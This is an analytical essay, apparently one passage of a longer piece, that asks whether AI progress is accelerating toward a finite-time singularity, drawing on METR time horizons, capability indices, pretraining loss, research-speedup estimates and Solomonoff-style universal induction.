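If growth were hyperbolic, the doubling times in the last column would shrink steadily. Instead, the horizon barely grew for over a year, then grew twelvefold in nine months. Its pace after that is uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.5 runs from 2.8 to 12 hours, so the doubling time in the third row could be anywhere between 76 and 182 days. If the true figure for Opus 4.5 is 12 hours, Opus 4.6 is no improvement.

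Part of the rapid growth in 2024 may come from the tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the doublings in the table's second row fall in the easier range below 30 minutes. But the last two rows lie above it, and their doubling times of two to four months are still much shorter than seven months.

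*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also compares curve shapes and finds that an exponential fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That comparison stops at March 2025, before most of the fast growth at long horizons, so it is weak evidence about 2026.

The best-known faster curve comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which horizons grow super-exponentially. When METR measured GPT-5 that August, the model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks 25 minutes long. A reader commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year, so that length would have had to grow almost tenfold in under five months.

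Other readers expected the acceleration to end. The recent gains came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for correct results. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that companies had been scaling this training up very quickly from a low level. Once it used about as much computing power as pretraining (the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict text), it would have to grow at the normal pace. The whole acceleration would then have put progress less than a year ahead of the old trend. *METR Time Horizons*, which put growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold before, also expected a return to the slower pace, but this hadn't happened by February 2026.

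*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fits two straight lines to the trend and puts the break in spring 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September. (Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer.) A commenter there objected that an extra line always improves the fit somewhat, even when it only matches the last few points more closely.

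In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to include errors in timing the human workers, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis also leaves one possible bias untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the human times for those tasks are too short, and the doubling time could change.

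### The tasks run out

In May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just 5 of those, and the times for the rest are estimates.

This ceiling makes it harder to tell the curves apart. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours, the next doubling takes four months, and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would become infinite after 40 months. It would reach 384 hours after about 16 months, compared with 20 months on an ordinary exponential. Given the errors above, nobody could reliably detect that difference, and METR's tasks run out before even the first of those doublings is complete.

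Longer tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. Time is a bigger problem than money, because timing someone on a one-year task takes a year. If the horizon followed a hyperbola, it would eventually exceed the time left until the singular date, and from then on nobody could finish timing the tasks before that date. We therefore couldn't observe this measure going to infinity unless someone found a way to estimate human times without humans.

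*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgment. For instance, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

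The gap may be much larger in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a different index, so it isn't a METR measurement. Some of the staff's requests may also have been impossible, and even a modest share of impossible tasks keeps an 80% horizon very short however good the model is.

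A low level is not evidence about the shape of the curve, since a curve that is 133 times lower throughout has the same doubling time. Naam's other finding matters more here. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the METR extrapolation or *AI 2027* implied. Four months is a short period, but the data come from the company's own research, where feedback should appear.

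### Has the capability index bent?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, avoids the need for very long tasks by combining scores from many benchmarks. If p is the share of a benchmark's questions that a model gets right, the index assumes

ln(p/(1 − p)) = s(C − D),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s how sharply the benchmark separates good models from bad ones. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores. A model can then have a score even if it never took the older, easier tests.

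The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so when the index rises in a straight line over time, the odds grow exponentially. Doubling the slope squares the factor by which the odds grow each year. If the odds on some benchmark tripled every year before the break, they would rise ninefold every year after it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared at least seven curve shapes on four measures of AI capability. Progress sped up on three of them around the time reasoning models arrived. On the fourth, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, progress followed one straight line throughout. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies hadn't been training their models for such conditions. So the acceleration may be limited to the kinds of work that companies chose to train for.

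Anthropic's models show a later break. METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Many people read this as a second acceleration, after the one in 2024.

The blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that the AI frontier has probably sped up only once. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, and because OpenAI led the field, the frontier's rate doubled too. Anthropic's rate hardly changed in 2024 and doubled in late 2025. If the frontier had doubled its rate again then, it would now be moving four times as fast as in 2023, and it isn't. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than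 OpenAI.

This is a good argument, though it doesn't rule out that AI assistance caused Anthropic's break, since two companies can speed up by similar amounts for different reasons. But on nostalgebraist's reading, both companies' lines were roughly straight before and after the break, whereas a feedback loop heading for infinity would keep making the line steeper.

Even the 1.9 figure depends on how one draws the lines. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) matches METR's data quite well with a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

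Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on the index in late 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Did the scaling law break in 2026?

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of measure, log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It shows how well a model predicts unseen text before any further training, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should track it. The model predicts text one small piece, or token, at a time, and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half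 would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In the nine months up to the analysis, it fell as much as it would have in five years at the old rate.

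Is this a failure of the scaling law? The usual form of the law is

L = E + a/C^α,

where L is the loss, C the computing power used in training and E a floor that no model can get below, because some text is unpredictable. If C grows exponentially at the rate g, then L falls by αg(L − E) a year. That yearly fall gets smaller as L approaches the floor, so steady growth in computing power should make the loss level off slowly. A sudden steepening is the opposite.

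But the law holds only for a given training method. A better method reaches the same loss with less computing power, which shifts the curve to the left without changing its shape. We can account for this by defining C as effective computing power, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the method. To produce the new slope, g must then be about seven times its previous value.

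Whether that is astonishing depends on how small g was before. If effective computing power had been tripling each year, it would now have to grow by a factor of 3^7, or about 2,200, each year. If it had been growing by only 30% a year, it would now have to grow by a factor of 1.3^7, or about 6, which would be good but ordinary for this industry.

The second case looks closer to the truth. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's data show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from what happened after pretraining. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did a year later. So OpenAI could already get a lower loss by spending more, but it mostly didn't do so.

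gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers this as the explanation to beat. OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With the problems solved and plenty of unused computing power available, several larger training runs could follow within months. None of it needs AI that improves AI.

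A rough calculation supports gw. Averaged over the four years since GPT-3.5, the loss fell by about 0.047 a year, which is twice the slope before the break and less than a third of the slope after it. If the research was just late, the average better reflects the underlying pace, and the slope should soon fall back. If AI is driving the speedup, the slope should stay where it is or get steeper. Pachocki expects a burst of new pretraining methods as early as 2027, and expects AI to help discover them.

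Some of the bend may also be an artifact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The newer method has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. If the figures don't correct for this, they understate the progress made in 2024 and make the later fall look more abrupt. OpenAI also admits that the sample of unseen code is small. Ord has said the shape of the graph might come from the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

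Loss fell seven times faster in 2026, but the capability indices stayed on their earlier trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation that METR published on 5 December. Loss measures how well a model predicts a single token, but a model writes thousands of tokens to solve a problem, and models differ in how well they use the extra ones. An earlier comparison fits this explanation. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so capability rose in 2024 with little change in loss.

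The 2026 data give loss by date, but the power law relates loss to computing power, so the data don't test the law. Testing it would require knowing how much computing power was used for each of the 13 models.

### Chips and revenue

Hyperbolic growth requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising, but for new AI computing power it has fallen. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) estimates the capacity to run AI agents on all the chips sold so far. This capacity grew faster, largely because newer chips suit that work better, but Epoch expects its growth to slow as well.

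Slower growth in chips doesn't rule out an explosion in software, which is the case Eth and Davidson considered, but it does mean that the physical part of the loop has not sped up. It also makes the steady progress in the capability indices a little more impressive, since researchers achieved it while one of their main inputs was growing more slowly.

At first glance, revenue looks more like a hyperbola. The leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold in 2026 at an annual rate, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). The growth rate is rising, as it would near a singular date.

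Todd then splits the total by company. OpenAI's revenue had been growing by about 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's by about 10 times. Suppose OpenAI grew 3.5-fold every year and Anthropic tenfold, with Anthropic starting at a tenth of the combined revenue. The total would grow 4.2-fold in the first year, then 5.1-fold, 6.6-fold and 8.2-fold. Its growth rate would rise even though neither company's did, but could never exceed tenfold a year. This happens with any total whose parts grow at different steady rates, because the fastest-growing part becomes a larger share of it. A hyperbola fitted to the combined revenue would therefore give a date when revenue becomes infinite, even though both companies were only growing exponentially.

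### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Capability curves can't show why progress sped up, so the most direct evidence on feedback would be a measurement of how much AI speeds up researchers. People have tried to measure this in at least three ways, and the results differ.

METR (2026) notes that Anthropic reported eight times as many merged lines of code with Mythos, and that staff estimated their own productivity gain at around fourfold. In METR's own survey, the estimate was about twofold. METR recommends great caution with such self-reports, and more code is not the same as more research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher gets done. The same page, METR's *Notes*, lists a study of programs that AI agents wrote to fix software problems.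 The programs passed the automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives better evidence, from a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models rather than AI with no AI, and it covered a single task whose result is easy to score. Still, that is a large speed-up for one new generation of models. By contrast, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the models of early 2025 had not made developers faster.

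The third way is to look at a whole company, and METR had unusual access to Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's conclusion that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speedup, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

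Outsiders can't check that last step. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public part of METR's case rests mainly on the index, which nostalgebraist's explanation fits about as well. METR's researchers saw more evidence than nostalgebraist did, so their judgment should be taken seriously, but it doesn't settle the twofold figure.

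Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and Google's internal index had risen steadily. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and investment. Weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). Both statements could be true if AI's help had grown just enough to keep the trend straight while new ideas got harder to find. They could also differ because one came from a technical report and the other from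 an interview.

OpenAI's own account, *Research acceleration* (2026), tracks agent use, researchers' time, code and experiments separately, without assuming that they add up to one multiplier. That seems wise, because if coding is half of a researcher's work and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55% as long, a speed-up of only 1.8 times.

Even a well-established twofold speed-up would not by itself show that progress is heading towards infinity. If AI makes research twice as fast and then stays equally helpful, progress is still exponential, only faster. For growth to reach infinity in a finite time, each generation of models has to increase the speed-up again, and the generations have to arrive faster and faster. A single estimate of the speed-up can't show whether either is happening. That would take a series of estimates made by the same method, along with the times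 between generations, and nobody has published such a series.

### An infinity that comes from the scale

All of these comparisons assume that equal steps on the vertical axis are equal gains in capability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has equal steps in the way a thermometer does. The index is like an IQ score, in that its intervals depend on the statistical model behind it. Loss is more like reaction time, which is related to intelligence in people but not proportional to it. The 2024 acceleration appeared in both the time horizon and the index, which people took as confirmation. *General capability* points out that both rely on similar benchmarks, which developers choose with current models in mind, so the same distortion could have bent both curves.

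Chess shows how much the choice of scale can matter. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds of winning grow exponentially, reaching ten to one after four years and a hundred to one after eight.

| Year | Elo advantage | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
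|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Its progress is linear in Elo, exponential in odds, and close to its maximum in games won. (The last column ignores draws.) Ord notes that differences in units have led people to conclude mistakenly that chess programs improve only linearly while other AI improves exponentially.

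Changing between Elo and odds can't create or remove an infinity. Elo is a logarithm of the odds, and if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Both would become infinite on the same date. The choice of scale therefore matters less for whether progress has a singular date than for whether it is exponential. This doesn't extend to scales with a maximum, on which a score can never become infinite.

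Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a common measure of reliability in engineering. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of making a mistake in each hour of work, and its developers lower that chance by one percentage point a year.

| Years left | Chance of a mistake per hour | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 5% | 20 hours |
| 2 | 2% | 50 hours |
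| 1 | 1% | 100 hours |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1,000 hours |
| 0 | 0% | Infinite |

The mean time between failures is 100/τ hours, the same hyperbola as in the population forecast. It becomes infinite at the predicted time, but this means only that the system has stopped making mistakes at one kind of work. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity because it disappears with a different measure, as it does in the middle column.

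The METR horizon behaves somewhat like this. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, halving that chance would double its horizon, and removing it would make the horizon infinite. The real figures fit this only roughly. With a constant risk, GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. Still, a lower risk of failure does mean a longer horizon, and an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sort of software tasks METR uses. Ord adds that such a model might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and that another model could be far better at much harder problems.

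It would also do little to drive a feedback loop, because a model that never fails is not necessarily faster. If someone found a convincing hyperbola in time horizons, it would therefore be weaker evidence for an infinity point than a hyperbola in the speed of research.

### Which way did the forecasters err?

Forecasters who doubted steep curves have recently done badly on AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. The largest errors came from the public and from superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it was 100 billion in July.

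Todd was more bullish than most, but his forecast was still too low. He had predicted that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. He was wrong by a factor of three in percentages and by a factor of 33 in odds, the scale on which the capability index is straight.

These misses show that progress was faster than people expected, but a steeper exponential would explain that as well as a hyperbola would. Forecasts can also overestimate progress. *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times what METR had measured for GPT-5 that August. Todd scored the forecasts of AI company leaders as slightly too optimistic.

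## What could an ideal predictor conclude from such data?

A forecast from a fitted curve depends on which curves someone chose to compare. Solomonoff spent most of his career on universal induction, which avoids this choice by comparing every pattern a computer could generate. His 1985 essay doesn't apply the method to the infinity point, but doing so shows how much anyone could learn from the data, even with unlimited computing power. A short series can favor a hyperbola over an exponential by hundreds to one and still contain almost no information about how the hyperbolic growth will end.

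### Every program that reproduces the data

Write the data as a string of 0s and 1s, and choose a computer to run programs on, called the reference machine. Many different programs will print this string and then continue with something else. Solomonoff, in *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, gives each of them the weight 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. This is the chance of writing the program by accident if a coin toss decides each bit. The weights add up to the algorithmic probability of the string x:

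P(x) = Σ 2^(−L).

To predict the next symbol, we compare the two ways in which the string could continue:

probability of a 1 = P(x1)/(P(x0) + P(x1)).

Suppose only two programs print the data. One is 10 bits long and prints a 1 next, while the other is 12 bits long and prints a 0. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the probability of a 1 is 80%. If a 0 appears instead, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one makes all further predictions. The full calculation includes infinitely many programs, some of which give probabilities instead of definite symbols. We multiply the weight of each of those by the probability it gave to the data.

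*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends the method as a compromise between two old principles. Epicurus wanted to keep every theory consistent with the data, and William of Ockham preferred the simplest. A theory that fits only because it lists many exceptions stays in the calculation but gets little weight, because the list makes its program long.

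No computer can carry out this calculation. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them all. We can get better approximations by running more programs for longer, but Solomonoff points out that we can never put a useful limit on the remaining error.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents a stronger result, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Every predictor that a computer can run, and so every predictor that people can use, must miss some patterns. For any such predictor, a second program can compute its forecast at each step and output a symbol to which the forecast gave a probability of 50% or less. The resulting sequence follows a rule, because a program generates it, but the predictor never learns that rule.

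The mathematician Olle Häggström (2013), in *Artificial intelligence and Solomonoff induction*, finds it contradictory to assume that everything in the world is computable and then put an incomputable predictor in it. He also objects to calling an impossible procedure optimal, since asking an infallible oracle would be better still. Rathmanner and Hutter compare the predictor to perfect chess, which is also unachievable but gives programmers something to approximate. Häggström would rather call the predictor an upper bound on performance. An upper bound is useful enough here, because a faster computer couldn't learn anything from the data that the ideal predictor couldn't.

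### Comparing an exponential with a hyperbola

In practice, people compare description lengths instead of running every program. Chris Wallace's 1968 version, minimum message length, uses a message with two parts. The first states the model, and the second encodes the data using that model. A more complicated model lengthens the first part but can shorten the second by fitting the data better.

Neither Solomonoff nor Rathmanner and Hutter apply this to an infinity point, so the figures below are a worked example, not a published result.

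Suppose there are 24 data points, the number of population estimates in the 1960 forecast. An exponential has two adjustable numbers, the starting level and the growth rate. A hyperbola has three, K, k and the singular date t0. With 24 points we can estimate each number only to within a margin proportional to 1/√24, and there is no point in stating it more precisely. The number of values worth distinguishing is therefore proportional to √24, and an extra number costs about

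½ log₂ 24 = 2.3 bits.

Describing the errors takes (24/2) · log₂ of the squared error in bits, plus a constant that is the same for both curves. If the hyperbola halves the squared error, it saves 12 bits. Its third number takes about 2.3 bits to describe, so it is still 9.7 bits ahead, which corresponds to odds of about 840 to 1. Reducing the squared error by 13% would be enough to offset the extra number.

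These odds are too high for most real data, because the calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Plagues, wars and inventions can push a series away from its trend for many observations in a row, and Farmer and Lafond's model allows for such lasting shocks. If 24 points contain only as much information as 8 independent ones, halving the squared error saves 4 bits and the third number takes 1.5 bits to encode, so the odds fall to less than 6 to 1.

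### The price of a future break

The ideal predictor also includes programs that follow the hyperbola until a certain year and then switch to another rule. Until that year they print the same numbers as the unbroken hyperbola, so data from before the switch can't distinguish them. This is Ord's point that local data can't settle the question, but description length still gives the programs relative weights, which depend only on how many extra bits it takes to describe the switch.

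Suppose the break could come in any of the next 64 years. Naming the year takes 6 bits, because 2^6 = 64, and the program needs more bits to describe the new regime. The table shows an assumed number of bits for each of three simple regimes, and each regime's resulting weight relative to the unbroken hyperbola.

| After the break, the quantity | Bits for the new regime | Bits including the year | Weight of a break in one given year | Weight of all 64 years together |
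|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays level | 3 | 9 | 1/512 | 1/8 |
| Grows exponentially | 4 | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/16 |
| Declines | 5 | 11 | 1/2,048 | 1/32 |

A change of course has a total probability of about 18%, although a break in any given year seems negligible and nothing in the data indicates one. Summing over the 64 possible years cancels the 6 bits spent on specifying the year, and the three regimes together have 7/32 the weight of the unbroken curve.

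*Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* explains that Wallace's minimum message length method selects a single best theory, while Solomonoff's method keeps a mixture. Here the theory with the shortest message has no break, so a forecaster who keeps only that theory leaves out the whole 18%.

As years pass without a break, the data rule out the programs that predicted one in those years. After 32 such years, the share held by programs with a later break falls to about 10%, so the longer the trend lasts, the more probable the predictor considers its continuation. Rathmanner and Hutter show more generally that after n identical symbols, the probability that the next one differs is roughly 2^(−b), where b is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. For most n, this probability falls somewhat faster than 1/n. But round numbers have shorter programs, so the predictor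 assigns a higher probability to a change after 1,000,000 identical observations than after 982,093. They consider this somewhat reasonable, and add that uncertainty about the exact count would smooth out the difference.

### When the curve has no next value

An exponential gives a number for every future year, even if the number is absurd, but a hyperbola does not. When k is 1, K/τ is undefined on the singular date and negative afterwards. With the 1960 forecast's k of 0.99, the curve has no real value after that date. A program that computes only this curve must therefore stop at the singular date or output meaningless values.

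Solomonoff's theory allows programs to stop. A program that stops after printing the data so far, x, adds to P(x) but not to P(x0) or P(x1), so the probabilities of the two continuations can add up to less than P(x). Sterkenburg calls the missing probability "lost". He doesn't discuss growth curves, but the definition applies to them too. In the example above, the unbroken hyperbola has 82% of the weight, all of which is lost at the singular date.

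Some people interpret lost probability as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg objects that a predictor meant to handle everything should treat the end of the world as one more possible observation. Solomonoff's formula for the next symbol avoids the question by dividing by P(x0) + P(x1), so only programs that output another symbol affect the prediction.

For predictions after the singular date, then, the share of the breaks rises from 18% to 100%. With the weights in the table, the quantity has a 57% chance of staying level, a 29% chance of growing exponentially and a 14% chance of declining. These percentages come entirely from our assumption that the three breaks take 3, 4 and 5 bits to describe. The 24 data points helped us choose the hyperbola and estimate its singular date, but they don't help us choose between the three breaks.

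Anyone who is certain that there will be observations after the singular date can discard the unbroken hyperbola today. If the date is 64 years away, doing so raises the chance of a break within 32 years from 9% to 50%.

Much of that jump depends on treating every year as equally likely. Between 64 years and one year before the singular date, a hyperbola with k = 1 doubles six times, and the first doubling takes 32 years. If the break is equally likely to come during each doubling, the chance that it comes within 32 years is only 17%. We can't tell from the curve alone whether to count years or doublings. Counting doublings makes sense if the growth ends at a physical limit, such as a minimum generation time. Counting years makes more sense if an outside change ends it, such as people deciding to have smaller families.

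Some ways for the growth to end don't require a separate rule or date. Yakovenko's cutoff adds a single number to the hyperbola, which turns the infinity into a peak. Data from long before the peak hardly constrain that number. A curve that stays finite can therefore take only a few more bits to describe than one that goes to infinity.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The main argument for trusting universal induction is a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Suppose a computable process generates the data, and the shortest program that describes this process is b bits long. The universal predictor includes this program with weight 2^(−b). It therefore assigns the data at least 2^(−b) times the probability that the true process assigns them.

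We can measure a forecaster's surprise at each symbol by −log₂ of the probability it gave to that symbol. The universal predictor's total surprise can then exceed that of the true process by at most b bits, however long the data continue. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the form given by Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, for strings of 0s and 1s,

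total expected squared error ≤ ½ (ln 2) · b ≈ 0.35b,

apart from a constant that depends on the reference machine. For a process of 400 bits, the limit is about 139. Since the total is finite, the errors must eventually shrink towards zero.

This result is remarkable for a method that assumes so little, but it is nearly useless for a short economic or demographic series. If we write each of the 24 data points with 10 binary digits, there are 240 symbols to predict. If the true process is also deterministic, a forecaster who always answers 50% has a squared error of 0.25 on every symbol, or 60 in total. The theorem guarantees only that the ideal predictor's total error is at most 139, more than twice as much. The guarantee becomes better than constant answers of 50% only after about 550 symbols.

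The theorem also doesn't determine when the errors will occur. If the true process is a hyperbola that breaks in a particular year, some of its 400 bits describe that year and the new regime. The predictor may do very well for centuries and then make its remaining errors at the turning point, when people most need a good forecast.

Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that the environment may follow a simple pattern and then suddenly change to a complex one. Their separate limit on future errors depends mainly on how much of the true process remains unknown after seeing the past data. In the table, describing the break after which the quantity stays level takes 9 bits that no past data can supply. By the same reasoning as before, this allows a further squared error of about 3. That is much smaller than 139, but it could fall on the leading digits of the forecast. The 1960 formula was wrong by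 a factor of 25 for 2026, an error of fewer than five binary digits.

### Who decides what is simple?

All these lengths depend on the reference machine. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) illustrates this with a puzzle about the made-up color "grue", which means green until 2020 and blue from then on. "Bleen" means the reverse. In English, "always green" is simpler than "green until 2020, then blue". In a language that has only "grue" and "bleen", the second is simpler because it is just "always grue". Likewise, a language with a short word for "hyperbolic until 2040, then level" would give that break a shorter description than continued growth.

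Changing the machine changes a program's length by at most the length of a translator between the two machines. But even a 20-bit translator could change the relative weights by a factor of a million, far more than the 840 to 1 in favor of the hyperbola.

Rathmanner and Hutter want to use a "natural" machine, which they suggest defining as one whose language a short program can translate for an agreed reference machine. Häggström replies that this is circular, because someone still has to choose the reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter admit the circularity but doubt that it matters much in practice, especially if we put all relevant scientific knowledge in front of the data. The combined string is then so long that the choice of machine should have little effect. Sterkenburg is less reassured, because for any given string, however long, someone could pick two machines that give it very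 different probabilities.

Solomonoff didn't want to remove the dependence and called it "a Necessary Feature". A forecaster who knows which functions are useful for a problem can build them into the machine, which makes programs that use them shorter. Without such knowledge the predictions still converge, but usually very slowly.

### Should the trend or the cause get more weight?

Rathmanner and Hutter argue for a general preference for simple patterns, which usually favors predicting that the trend will continue. After seeing only black ravens, nobody thinks the next one is equally likely to be any color. If every continuation were equally likely, we could learn nothing from the past, yet people do learn from it. On this view, it is reasonable to give the unbroken hyperbola its 82% probability until the data depart from it.

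But the convergence theorem does not show that trends should continue. As Sterkenburg points out, the predictor's reliability comes from giving some weight to every computable process, and it isn't clear what simplicity adds. In the example, we could give the breaks 90% of the weight at the start instead of 18%. The theorem would still hold, with slightly different constants.

Pierre-Simon Laplace recognized that predictions should take causal knowledge into account. By his rule, after n successes in a row, the chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2). He believed that the sun had risen 1,826,213 times, which gives a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that it won't rise tomorrow. Rathmanner and Hutter recount that he immediately added that this applies only to someone who knows nothing about why the sun rises, and that the chance of a sunrise is far greater. Critics who overlooked this remark pointed out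 that the rule gives a 10-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance. Knowing the mechanism behind a trend can make us more confident that it will continue, as with the sun, or less confident, as with the old man.

When a curve reaches infinity at a finite date, causal knowledge should usually outweigh extrapolation from the curve. The data contain no information about what happens after that date, so a prediction that ignored causes would depend only on the choice of reference machine.

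Universal induction can use causal knowledge if someone supplies it. Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways to do this: treat the knowledge as earlier observations, or give it to every program as extra input before measuring the program's length. For example, the birth rate limits how fast a population can grow. A program given birth records can calculate when the hyperbola would reach this limit, so it doesn't need 6 bits to specify the year. Switching to exponential growth at the limit then takes 4 bits instead of 10. Continuing the hyperbola now requires an extra rule that raises birth rates several-fold, which might take 10 bits. The odds change from 1,024 to 1 against the switch to 64 to 1 in its favor. These bit counts are again assumptions, but the odds reverse without a better curve fit or a different theory of induction.

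Wrong data harms a prediction as much as missing data does. An ideal predictor given only a list of milestones would also extrapolate the compilers' preference for recent events.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In his 1985 essay, Solomonoff listed selective data among the limits on prediction, along with imperfect models, scarce computing power and quantum mechanics. He also listed the effect of making a prediction public, which he considered very important when predicting social action.

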